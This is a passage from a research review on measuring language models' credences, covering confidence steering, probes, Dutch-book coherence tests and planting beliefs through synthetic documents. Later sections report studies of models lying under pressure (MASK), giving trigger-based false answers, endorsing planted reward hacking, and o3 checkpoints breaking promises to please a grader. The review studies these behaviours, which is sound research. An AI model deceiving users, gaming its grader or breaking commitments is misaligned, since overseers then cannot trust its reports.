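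Miao and Ungar could change the stated confidence a lot with their direction. On maths problems, it moved Llama's average confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A direction taken from a base model also worked on its post-trained version, which suggests that post-training leaves this part of the model partly intact. Transfer between subjects varied by model. Directions found on maths problems moved Llama's confidence on general-knowledge questions between 4% and 76%, but Qwen's only between 58% and 69%.

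The model solved the problems in an unsteered run and was steered only while rating its confidence in a separate run, so these results don't show that accuracy stays fixed under steering. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that solved problems and rated its confidence in the same response, its accuracy fell as its stated confidence changed.

Ji and colleagues steered models while they answered, making them hedge more on questions where their repeated answers disagreed. For Llama, confident false answers fell from 32% to 22% of responses, while correct answers fell only from 48.5% to 46.4%. But refusals rose from 19% to 28%. On one dataset of questions about obscure subjects, Mistral's refusals rose from 15% to 44%. Steering along the hedging direction therefore changed whether the models answered, as well as how they phrased their answers. These results are consistent with either a change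 of style that had side effects or a real loss of confidence.

Different ways of expressing doubt may not share one internal control either. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. The clues ruled out either two boxes, which made the answer certain, or only one, in which case the model should have expressed doubt. The researchers found 20 internal features that pushed the model towards "might" or "could", and amplified them threefold when it had been wrongly certain.

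| How the model expresses doubt | Wrongly certain cases | Corrected by amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A score below 5 out of 5 | 241 | 1 |

A developer who relied on these features to reduce overconfidence would fix the wording but barely change the numbers. The amplification that changed the wording may have been too weak to change the scores, because the model gave the score "5" an average probability of 95% in these cases. The researchers also amplified the features only where they knew the model should be unsure, so the experiment shows that the features can produce doubt, but not that they would produce it in the right cases.

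Kumaran's steering experiment comes closest to separating the two kinds of confidence. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4, removed the part that overlapped with the direction for token probability, and steered the model with the remainder. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. The non-overlapping part of the token-probability direction also affected this decision, so the model seems to use both. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.80, too close to separate, so the division may not exist in every model.

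### What a probe's number means

The main difficulty for this view is that a probe trained on true and false statements learns to predict truth from the activations, which may contain more information than the model's beliefs reflect. For the model that was 90% sure of its answers about obscure films but right only 60% of the time, a probe could learn to return 60% whenever the activations indicate that a question is about such a film. The probe would then be recalibrating the model from its activations instead of its stated numbers. The linear map in *BaseCal* needed no labels, but it is also unclear whether its output is what the model believes.

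*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives direct evidence that probes can read information the model does not use. It found that probes could recover both correctness and stated confidence from places in the network where altering the activations did not change the confidence the model stated.

The scale of a probe's output also depends partly on the researcher's choices. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements gives a claim a probability of 70%. If the researcher retrains it with three times as many true statements of the same kinds, logistic regression will roughly triple the odds, from 7/3 to 7, and the claim will get about 88%, even though the model hasn't changed. The arithmetic is the same as for a reward shift, with the mix of training examples in place of the developer's weights.

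Calibrating the probe on held-out questions sets the probe's scale by matching it to outcomes. Miao and Ungar did this, then steered each stated confidence towards the probe's estimate, which cut calibration error from 15–36 percentage points to 3–11. But like any recalibration, this would also remove sincere overconfidence.

A researcher could train the probe on the model's decisions instead of the truth, as Kumaran did. The probe's output is then as ambiguous as those decisions, because a model may withhold an answer out of low credence or caution. When Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the prompt, the models withheld fewer answers overall.

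### Whether intervention can show use

Defenders of the view can reply that researchers can change activations as well as read them. If changing a pattern of activations changes the model's behaviour as a change of belief would, the model must be using that pattern. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. A researcher finds the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes them towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, the pattern was guiding its advice. If the pattern represented only hedging, the model might still recommend the umbrella but add "perhaps".

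The best-known result of this kind is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemma 3 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They built a confidence direction by comparing questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with questions where it was only slightly more probable. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered strongly towards high confidence.

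They attribute about 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a changed rule for turning confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because they measured the change in confidence by how much probability moved from the "abstain" option to the best answer. The model abstained whenever "abstain" was the most probable option, so they were nearly measuring the decision they meant to explain. The direction may also encode a willingness to answer rather than a belief about being right.

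Another result from the same paper avoids this problem, though it is only a correlation. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's token probabilities before it had the option to abstain. These probabilities predicted its later abstentions with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. This is good evidence that some form of confidence guides the decision.

Intervention answers part of the objection because it can exclude information that the model ignores. A convincing test would show that changing one internal quantity changes the model's stated number, wording, bets and conclusions together. No experiment described here shows all of this, and in the one with the hidden objects, the wording and the numbers diverged.

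Even a successful test would not show which credence each value of the internal quantity represents. Suppose researchers find a quantity that makes a model check its work whenever it falls below 2. They could label 2 as a credence of 80% or of 90%, and every intervention would have the same result under either label. They could set the scale by measuring the quantity when the prompt states a chance outright, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with 80 red balls in 100. This assumes that the model represents a stated chance in the same way as its own uncertainty about a film or a diagnosis. Probes transfer poorly between subjects, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers could test it on models with deliberately planted beliefs.

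## The view that there is no single credence to recover

The views so far all assume that a model has a single credence, though they disagree about where to find it. Sceptics doubt this assumption because a model's answers can break the rules of probability, and can change with the wording of a question or with the reasoning the model writes first. If a model has no single credence, correcting for a reward shift won't produce one.

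This would also affect how to read much of the research. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute a credence to a model mean it literally, as a factual claim about the model. If there is no fact about what the model's credence is, the claim is false, even if the number is a good forecast.

### How a Dutch book works

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns 60% to one outcome and 50% to another when exactly one of them must happen, as with an event and its negation. If the agent will buy or sell a contract that pays $1 on each outcome, priced at its stated probability, a bettor can sell it both contracts for $1.10. Only one contract pays out, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the agent had stated 50% and 40%, the bettor could have bought both contracts from it for 90 cents and made the same profit. Philosophers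 call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book.

In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all of the stated probabilities. Ramsey had earlier mentioned the idea in passing. We can use this theorem to test whether a set of answers could all express one coherent set of credences. The test doesn't require knowing any outcomes, and it doesn't measure whether the answers are accurate.

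Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure of incoherence. They let a bettor spread one unit of stakes over any of the events and find the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, negative for a bet against it. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A computer can solve this quickly as a linear program. For the stated probabilities of 60% and 50%, the bettor sells half of each contract and makes 0.05.

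The same figure measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Lowering both by 5 percentage points, to 55% and 45%, makes them add up to 100%, and no smaller adjustment would.

### Coherence tests on language models

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% but gave the combined range 81.67%, which is 3.3 points more than their sum.

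Over 100 stock-date pairs, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So GPT-OSS-120B's answers typically needed an adjustment of about 0.2 percentage points to become coherent, while Mistral's needed about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

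GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included an irrelevant note, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The most disruptive notes increased its incoherence about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, almost all of the incoherence disappeared.

Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions about real future events, such as whether a film will get a rating of at least 95%. They tested whether models followed three rules: probabilities must add up to one, a rating of at least 95% can't be more likely than one of at least 90%, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. In separate conversations, the models broke nearly every rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. These rates measure how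 often the models broke a rule, not by how much.

Measures other than stated probabilities have the same problem. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that well-calibrated methods of estimating confidence can still give different results when a prompt is reworded.

### Lower confidence in easier questions

*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) introduces a set of coherence tests called CoherenceBench. In one test, models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. A companion paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), explains the test, which uses two-step questions such as "Who is the mayor of the city where this author was born?" The easier version supplies the city. The researchers had a Qwen model answer each version 16 times and took the share of answers that agreed as its confidence.

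When the researchers used stated confidence instead, the model broke the rule in only 4.9% of cases, but mainly because it was almost always close to 100% sure. It was just as sure of answers that contradicted one another. On a set of factual questions, its stated confidence in rival answers added up to about 600% on average.

Matta and colleagues point out that the 31% could arise either because the model's credences are incoherent or because the agreement among its answers does not reflect its credences. A third explanation is that a coherent agent can break this rule. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the mayor because it wrongly believes that the author was born in Paris. Told that the author was born in Lyon, whose mayor it can't recall, it should become less confident. Chance could also account for some cases, since 16 answers give only a rough estimate. The 31% is therefore weaker evidence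 against a single credence than the rival answers that add up to 600%.

### Updating on evidence

Coherence also limits how credences may change. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease, and expects a test to be positive for 80% of people who have it and 20% of those who don't. By Bayes' theorem, its probability after a positive test should be

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.2},$$

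or about 63%. If it states 50% instead, its four answers can't all belong to one set of credences.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured this kind of mismatch for several methods of giving a model evidence. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places.

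In the example, the 50% might be closer to the truth than the 63%. The 50% would then reflect information about such patients that the model's first three answers left out. A researcher looking for the model's credence after the test would have two candidates, and the 63%, which follows from the model's other answers, would be the worse forecast.

A model's activations may provide another candidate for its credence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of games with hidden information, beliefs read from activations followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than stated beliefs did. Updating got worse as the games went on.

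Reasoning makes models' updates much more coherent. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions about animals and compared their updates with the models' own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. Without reasoning, the models departed from Bayes' theorem after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In another task, the prompt supplied all the probabilities, and reasoning models got almost exactly the right result. This shows that the models can do the calculation, but it doesn't test whether their own credences are coherent.

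### Why predicting text can produce incoherent answers

Some of the incoherence may come from how language models produce answers. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein imagines a model that gives "yes" a probability of 40% when asked whether A is true, 40% for B, and 80% for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent if A and B can't both be true. But a model that always writes its most likely answer will say no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". Goldstein argues that stated probabilities have a similar problem, because the most likely statement about an event's probability is not the same as the probability itself.

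The example also counts against the sceptics, because it shows that coherent numbers inside a model can produce contradictory answers. Goldstein replies that those numbers aren't beliefs, because they select words directly instead of combining with desires to select actions. That reply is harder to defend now that experiments have linked models' token probabilities to their later decisions to abstain from answering.

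Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, identifies a problem with the training objective, which can reward a model for giving the same claim different probabilities depending on how the question is worded. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and that 70% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 30% of those who deny it. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. A bettor could then buy a $1 bet on the claim for 30 cents after an informal question and sell it for 70 cents after a formal one, making 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

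The model's predictions about the text are not mistaken, because style is evidence of who is writing, but a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove this gap between text probabilities and world probabilities, though later training might.

### Training a model to be coherent

Since the guaranteed profit is a number, developers can train a model to reduce it. Andrews (2026) proposes using it as a penalty in *Revealed Rationality*. Matta and colleagues do this in *Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation*. They ask a model logically related questions that follow four patterns and penalize it for the Dutch books its answers allow. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on unfamiliar types of question.

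This could reveal a credence that the model already had or create one, and the penalty can't show which. An agent that starts at 60% and 50% can avoid the penalty by moving to 55% and 45%, to 60% and 40%, or even to 100% and 0%.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show that this is a practical problem. In one, training against a bettor made small models far more coherent, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration fixed this. With a 7-billion-parameter model, incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model was almost completely certain about most questions.

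Better accuracy after such training wouldn't show that the training had revealed a belief either, because moving any incoherent set of answers to the nearest coherent set (by squared distance) always reduces the total Brier loss. For example, if a model gives an event 60% and its negation 50%, moving to 55% and 45% lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The trained model's answers would be better evidence of a belief if they matched choices the model made before the training. If its choices changed along with its answers, the training probably created a new credence.

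### Whose credence it would be

If one person gives an event 60% and another gives its negation 50%, neither is incoherent, but a bettor could still profit by trading with both. So a Dutch book made from answers in different conversations counts against a model's credence only if the same believer gave all the answers.

The believer could be the model's weights (its trained parameters), which every conversation shares. It could be the model in one conversation, including everything written there so far. Or it could be a persona, a character the model takes on, such as a cautious doctor. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of these, if any, is a mind, and think the best candidates are a running instance of the model and two kinds of persona, one tied to an instance and the other to the model. Goldstein likewise separates "the agent of the model" from "the agent of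 the context", and thinks his argument is much more damaging to the first.

Which tests are fair depends on what we count as the believer. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews recommends testing coherence within one role, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across different roles. The high coherence within single conversations may not show that the conversation is the believer, because the model can see its earlier answers. After writing "60%" for a claim, it can subtract from 100 to get 40% for the negation, even if it had no view about either.

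*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder, includes an experiment that separates the weights from the conversation. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on the three tasks from their main study. For each case, a model wrote five independent pieces of reasoning, for example about how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without having to settle on a number. They then continued from each piece several times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases per task, each model gave 750 answers per task.

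About half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. The facts of the case and the weights were the same each time, so this part of the variation belongs to the conversation. The other half remained even among answers that followed the same reasoning. (These are shares of the variation within a case, so they don't show how large that variation was.)

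Different conversations with a model did not produce independent beliefs either. The model's probability judgments and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning, but they usually still predicted each other somewhat when the reasoning differed. The weights therefore seem to fix a rough opinion that each conversation develops differently.

A model's credence may change when it reasons. People also change their minds by thinking, so this is compatible with the model having a credence at each moment, but a researcher has to specify which moment. Another run of the reasoning may also end with a different credence. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when a model repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question, its probabilities drift at first, although its own answers give it no new evidence.

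### Whether incoherence rules out a credence

One reply is that people are incoherent too. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models depart from the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors, and few people conclude from those errors that humans have no degrees of belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* adds that an agent can truthfully report beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. This reply is a good answer to the claim that a single Dutch book disproves belief, but it is less useful for finding an exact number, since people may not have exact credences either.

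Another reply is that a model may have a single credence but report it with random error. If its credence is 55% and the error moves its answers a few points either way, the answers will often be incoherent, but averaging many of them will recover the 55%. That may describe some models, but not GPT-OSS-120B in the stock experiment, which gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time and became only slightly more coherent when its answers were averaged. Its errors came mostly from the questions, each of which moved the answer by a fixed amount. A single credence could still lie behind those answers, but to recover it, a researcher would need to know how each question distorts it.

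The best reply is that capable models are often close to coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break logical and probabilistic rules less often, and the strongest models' choices and judgments mostly fit a single hidden number. GPT-OSS-120B's answers about stocks were typically within 0.2 points of a coherent set. With the most disruptive notes, the distance was only about 2 points, which would change few decisions.

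However, coherence does not simply increase with capability. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The stock questions may also be unusually easy to answer coherently, because the prompt included 60 returns that a model could use to estimate every probability. A distance of 2 points on those questions does not guarantee a similar distance on a question about a war or a new drug.

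The evidence counts against the assumption that a model has one exact credence for each claim, which exists before any reasoning and stays the same however the claim is worded. It doesn't support the stronger claim that models have no credences at all.

### Intervals and orderings

A model might instead have a credence that covers a range. Dragonevskiy uses a standard result from the statistician Peter Walley, which is that such intervals avoid a guaranteed loss as long as at least one coherent set of probabilities fits inside them. An agent that gives an event 50% to 60% and its negation 40% to 50% meets this condition, because 55% and 45% fit. Intervals of 60% to 70% and 50% to 60% do not, because even the lowest figures add up to 110%. A wide interval can therefore express ignorance without being incoherent.

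A researcher could estimate an interval by asking a question in many wordings and after many different lines of reasoning. But a reward shift would move the whole interval. If it doubled the odds, for example, an interval of 10–20% would become 18–33%. An interval can represent a vague or unstable credence, but it doesn't solve the identification problem.

A model might also only rank claims by confidence, without having a particular degree of confidence in any of them. Smolin and Wilder suggest something close to this for weaker models, which may not hold their beliefs as probabilities. A ranking is easier to recover than a credence because it stays the same if the reward leads the model to double the odds it states for every claim. The ranking could still change if the shift varies by subject, for example if the model becomes extra cautious about medicine.

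An ordering is enough for someone who has time to check ten of a model's hundred answers and wants to start with the most doubtful. An engineer who will close a bridge if the risk of failure is above 15% needs more than an ordering. An interval from 3% to 8% may be enough, but one from 10% to 20% is not, because it includes 15%.

Plans with many steps require more precise credences. If an agent's plan has ten independent steps and its credence that each will succeed ranges from 90% to 95%, its credence that the whole plan will succeed ranges from about 35% to 60%. Checking a model's honesty also requires precision. If a model's credence in a claim ranges from 60% to 75%, an overseer who knew this could object to a stated "95%", but would have no grounds for calling either "62%" or "74%" a misreport.

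## Testing a recovery method when the true credence is unknown

Each view has a method for recovering a model's credence, but nobody knows the true credence, so the result can't be checked. Even in the robot-arm experiment, where the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every outcome, they didn't know what the model believed. The most direct test is to plant a credence in a model, train the model separately to overstate or hedge, and see which methods recover the planted value.

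### What the rival views predict

Suppose researchers make up a brand of pump and train a model on thousands of repair logs and customer letters about it. In these documents, 70% of the pumps fail within a year. The model has read nothing else about the pump, so its credence that a given pump will fail within a year should be about 70%.

The views differ on whether later training changes this credence or only how the model reports it. To find out, the researchers reward assertive answers on unrelated subjects until the model states a 90% chance of failure. In a separate conversation, they ask it to order as many spares as 100 customers will need in a year, without mentioning probabilities. If the reward changed only the report, as people who trust the base model expect, the model will order about 70. An order for 90 would suggest that the belief had changed and that the base model's number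 was out of date. An interpretationist would accept either result and infer the credence from the order.

They also disagree about whether a model can score well by stating a probability it doesn't believe. The researchers could use a proper scoring rule to train the model on forecasts for a batch of pumps where only 40% fail, so that it learns to state 40%. If the model now believes the probability it states, it should order about 40 spares. If it has only learned what to write when someone asks for a probability, it will still order about 70.

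Sceptics doubt that a model has the same credence in every context. If it does, its answers may be noisy, but they should centre on the same value whether it states a number, completes a sentence or orders spare parts. Sceptics expect the centre to depend on the format, for example 70% for stated numbers and 55% for token probabilities.

### A worked design

A full test would use many invented products, each with evidence supporting a failure rate of 30%, 50% or 70%. After planting these credences in a model, the researchers would make three copies and reward one for hedged wording, one for neutral wording and one for assertive wording, without mentioning the products in this later training. The table shows the stated probabilities to expect if the rewards act like the simple bonus described earlier (with $k = -1$ for hedging and $k = 0.5$ for assertiveness) and don't change the credences.

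| Evidence supports | Hedged copy states | Neutral copy states | Assertive copy states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

A method succeeds if it returns the value in the left-hand column for all three copies. If the assertive copy states more than 50% in the 50% row, the reward, like the biased reward models, favours high numbers and not just extreme ones.

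Success would look slightly different for each method.

| Method | Pattern that would count as success |
|---|---|
| Reading the base model, or dividing out the reward | The planted values for all three copies, even when the documents dwell on failures more than their counts justify |
| Training the stated number with a proper score | After scoring on other subjects, all three copies state the planted values and order spares to match |
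| Inferring the credence from choices | For a product planted at 70%, every copy acts at thresholds up to 65% and at none from 75% |
| Reading activations with a probe | A probe trained on other subjects gives the planted values for all three copies, and changing what it reads changes both statements and orders |

If the sceptics are right, these methods will disagree even for the neutral copy. Some planted values should also differ from the outcomes the researchers use for scoring, as with the batch of pumps that failed 40% of the time. Otherwise a method that had only learned the outcomes could pass.

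If a method returns 90% for the assertive copy, it may have failed, or the reward may really have raised the credence. The researchers could make this easier to judge by rewarding assertiveness only when a certain word appears in the prompt. If the model still states 70% without the word, its weights still carry the planted value. The word might change the credence while it is in the conversation, but it can't have erased what the model learned.

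### Probabilities planted with coin tosses

None of the studies described here used the whole design, but several used parts of it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Evidence scattered across training documents can therefore give a model something like a probability that none of those documents contains.

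In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted probabilities through the prompt instead. An ideal observer who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, should assign a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next toss. The researchers gave nine open models this evidence in several forms, including the full record of tosses, a summary of the counts and a source's claim about the rate. They then compared each model's token probability of heads with its written estimate of how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads.

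Which measure responded to the evidence depended largely on the form of the evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token probability moved by 0.74 points for each point of difference in a record of 64 tosses, but by only 0.01 for each point in a claimed rate. Written estimates from the three smallest models showed the opposite pattern, moving by 0.02 to 0.32 points for each point in the record, but mostly by 0.5 to 1 for rates and counts given in words. Some larger models' estimates followed the record much more closely, and those from Qwen3.8-27B moved by 0.97 points for each point.

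A serious problem with planted-credence tests is that researchers could decide which recovery method wins by how they plant the value. With small models, planting it through repair logs would favour reading token probabilities, while planting it through a sentence saying that 70% of pumps fail would favour asking the model. A fair test has to plant each value in more than one way.

Li and colleagues also show that a method can return the right number and still miss part of the belief. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both support a probability of 50%, but after one more head, the first should rise to 60% and the second only to about 51%. The researchers therefore measured how many new tosses an existing belief was worth, which should be 64 for a belief based on 64 tosses. Across the nine models, the measured value ranged from 20 to 53 when the models had seen the record, and from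 9 to 151 when they had seen a summary. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the value was between 58 and 67 for either form. Researchers should therefore test how a planted credence changes with new evidence, as well as reading it once.

A language model may also misread the evidence. If it draws a credence of 60% from documents that support 70%, a method that returns 60% is right but will be scored as wrong. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, avoids this problem by recovering the probability that an independent statistical model derives from the evidence, and makes no claim about what the language model believes. In one example, the statistical model gives a patient a 60% chance of needing urgent care. A language model gives a total probability of 55% to the phrases "urgent review" and "immediate escalation",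 split in proportions that depend on the prompt. The method adds the two probabilities, then uses other cases to learn how to convert a total of 55% into the statistical model's figure.

### Facts planted by training on documents

Researchers have much more experience planting whole facts than planting probabilities. The usual technique, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

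Researchers tested whether the model used each planted fact in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged. In one test, the prompt said that the model had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Most planted beliefs survived, including in debates with a second model. Those that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

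The researchers also compared the trained models with models that had only read the false fact in a persuasive prompt. A standard truth probe classified most of the false facts as true in both cases, yet the prompted models often dropped them when challenged. In a planted-credence test, a probe could similarly return the right number just by detecting what was said in the conversation.

Planting facts one at a time takes a lot of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the share of responses that acted on a tagged fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions about facts the model had not seen in training. The model abandoned these beliefs under pressure more often than beliefs planted by training on each fact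 separately were abandoned. A design with hundreds of invented products could use a similar method. But the 86% doesn't measure degree of belief, because a model that is certain of 86% of the facts could get the same score as one that is moderately confident of all of them.

The planted-credence design trains the model again after planting, but Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that a planted belief can pass the usual tests and then fail to work as expected in later training. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. They then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems, which tends to make models misbehave in other ways too. A prompt saying cheating was acceptable prevented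 this spread, but the planted belief didn't. Average misbehaviour scores in individual runs were 0.37 to 0.55 with the planted belief and 0.25 to 0.36 without it.

One possible explanation is that the documents strengthened an existing link in the model between cheating and bad behaviour. When Jose and Stastny instead planted a new link between cheating and particular ethical opinions, later training spread those opinions as intended. This is a reason to use invented pumps rather than change a model's credence in something familiar, since the model has nothing to unlearn about invented pumps.

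### Models that answer falsely

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, produced the mismatch between belief and report directly by training models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains that researchers can train a probe on prompts without "Bob" and then use it on prompts with the name.

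The best probing method recovered 89% of the accuracy gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well it ranked true answers above false ones. On questions harder than those in its training data, it recovered 75%. If a model ranked answers correctly 90% of the time without "Bob" in the context and 50% of the time with it, recovering 89% of the gap would mean the probe ranked them correctly about 86% of the time. This is good evidence that probes can find the true answer when a model reports a false one. But the models were following a simple rule for giving wrong answers, and the researchers graded the probe against the truth, so the result doesn't show whether it could tell a credence of 70% from one of 90%.

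*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same mismatch in ordinary models. Each of its 1,500 examples pressures a model to say something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times without pressure, plus two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. If the unpressured answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a pressured statement that contradicts them counts as a lie. Among the early 2025 models in the paper's table, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

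Two checks support these automatic labels. On 150 examples, human labels agreed with them 86.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of cases.

MASK compares a model's pressured and unpressured answers, so it can't detect a reward shift that affects both. If a model has a credence of 30% in a claim but training has taught it to affirm the claim in both contexts, its answers will agree and MASK will count it as honest. Asking the model whether it lied wouldn't help if the same training shaped that answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* presents its finding that one hidden number explains many answers as support for studies like MASK. The finding supports the assumption that strong models have beliefs to measure, but not the assumption that an unpressured answer reports those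 beliefs without distortion.

### When a planted belief spreads to other beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come closest to planting a belief and checking a method against a known answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they try to measure how far a model does what it thinks its grader (the program that scores its work in training) will reward. They change the model's belief about what the grader rewards and measure how its behaviour changes.

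To test the method, researchers trained three copies of a model, each to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). They then used documents to plant a belief about one authority's taste in coding style, such as a preference for compact list expressions over loops. Each copy should have responded most to documents about the authority it had learned to please, but the copies responded about equally whichever authority the documents described.

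The models' written reasoning showed that the copy trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted the style because it had read that EU law required compact expressions and concluded that the leadership must want to follow EU law. The researchers call this belief transfer. It isn't necessarily a fault of the planting technique, since a sensible person might also infer one group's wishes from another's.

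The researchers' solution was to plant two opposite preferences together. In one version, the grader prefers compact expressions and users prefer loops, and in the other the preferences are swapped. They then measured the difference in behaviour between the two versions. In one test, the copy trained to please the grader used compact expressions 81 percentage points more often when the grader, rather than users, preferred them. The method identified the right authority for the grader and leadership copies in all four sets of coding tasks, but for the user copy in only one. The researchers attribute this to the weak training of the user copy, which is plausible but hard to check.

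They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results show that planted beliefs can guide consequential actions, which a model's answers to direct questions could not show.

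A planted credence could spread in the same way. A model that learns that one invented pump fails 70% of the time may conclude that the manufacturer's other pumps are bad too, and a reward for assertive wording may lead it to infer that its evidence is usually strong. The researchers could plant 70% for pump A and 30% for pump B in one copy of the model, then swap the values in another. If spreading raised every credence by 10 points, a perfect method would return 80% for pump A in the first copy and 40% in the second, and the difference would still be the planted 40 points.

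However, a method can get the contrast roughly right and still return the wrong credences. If training doubled the odds the model states, a method that took those statements at face value would return 82% and 46%. The difference of 36 points is close to the planted 40 points, but both numbers are well above the credences. The comparison is therefore a better test of whether a method responds to the right belief than of whether the number it returns is correct.

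Højmark and colleagues also found a case of the problem that the planted-credence design is meant to test. When they set EU law against OpenAI's leadership, the copy trained to please the leadership correctly named EU law's preference only 27% of the time. Recall recovered when they used the same documents without the opposing set, so they attribute such failures mainly to a tendency to name a different authority rather than to a missing belief. If they are right, earlier training had distorted the model's report of a belief it held.

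### How far to trust a successful test

A method that recovers planted credences may still fail on natural ones, because a model may store the two differently. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to find any direction that separated false statements from true ones. The probes picked out most of the planted falsehoods, but missed those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the probes picked out, since the generated documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

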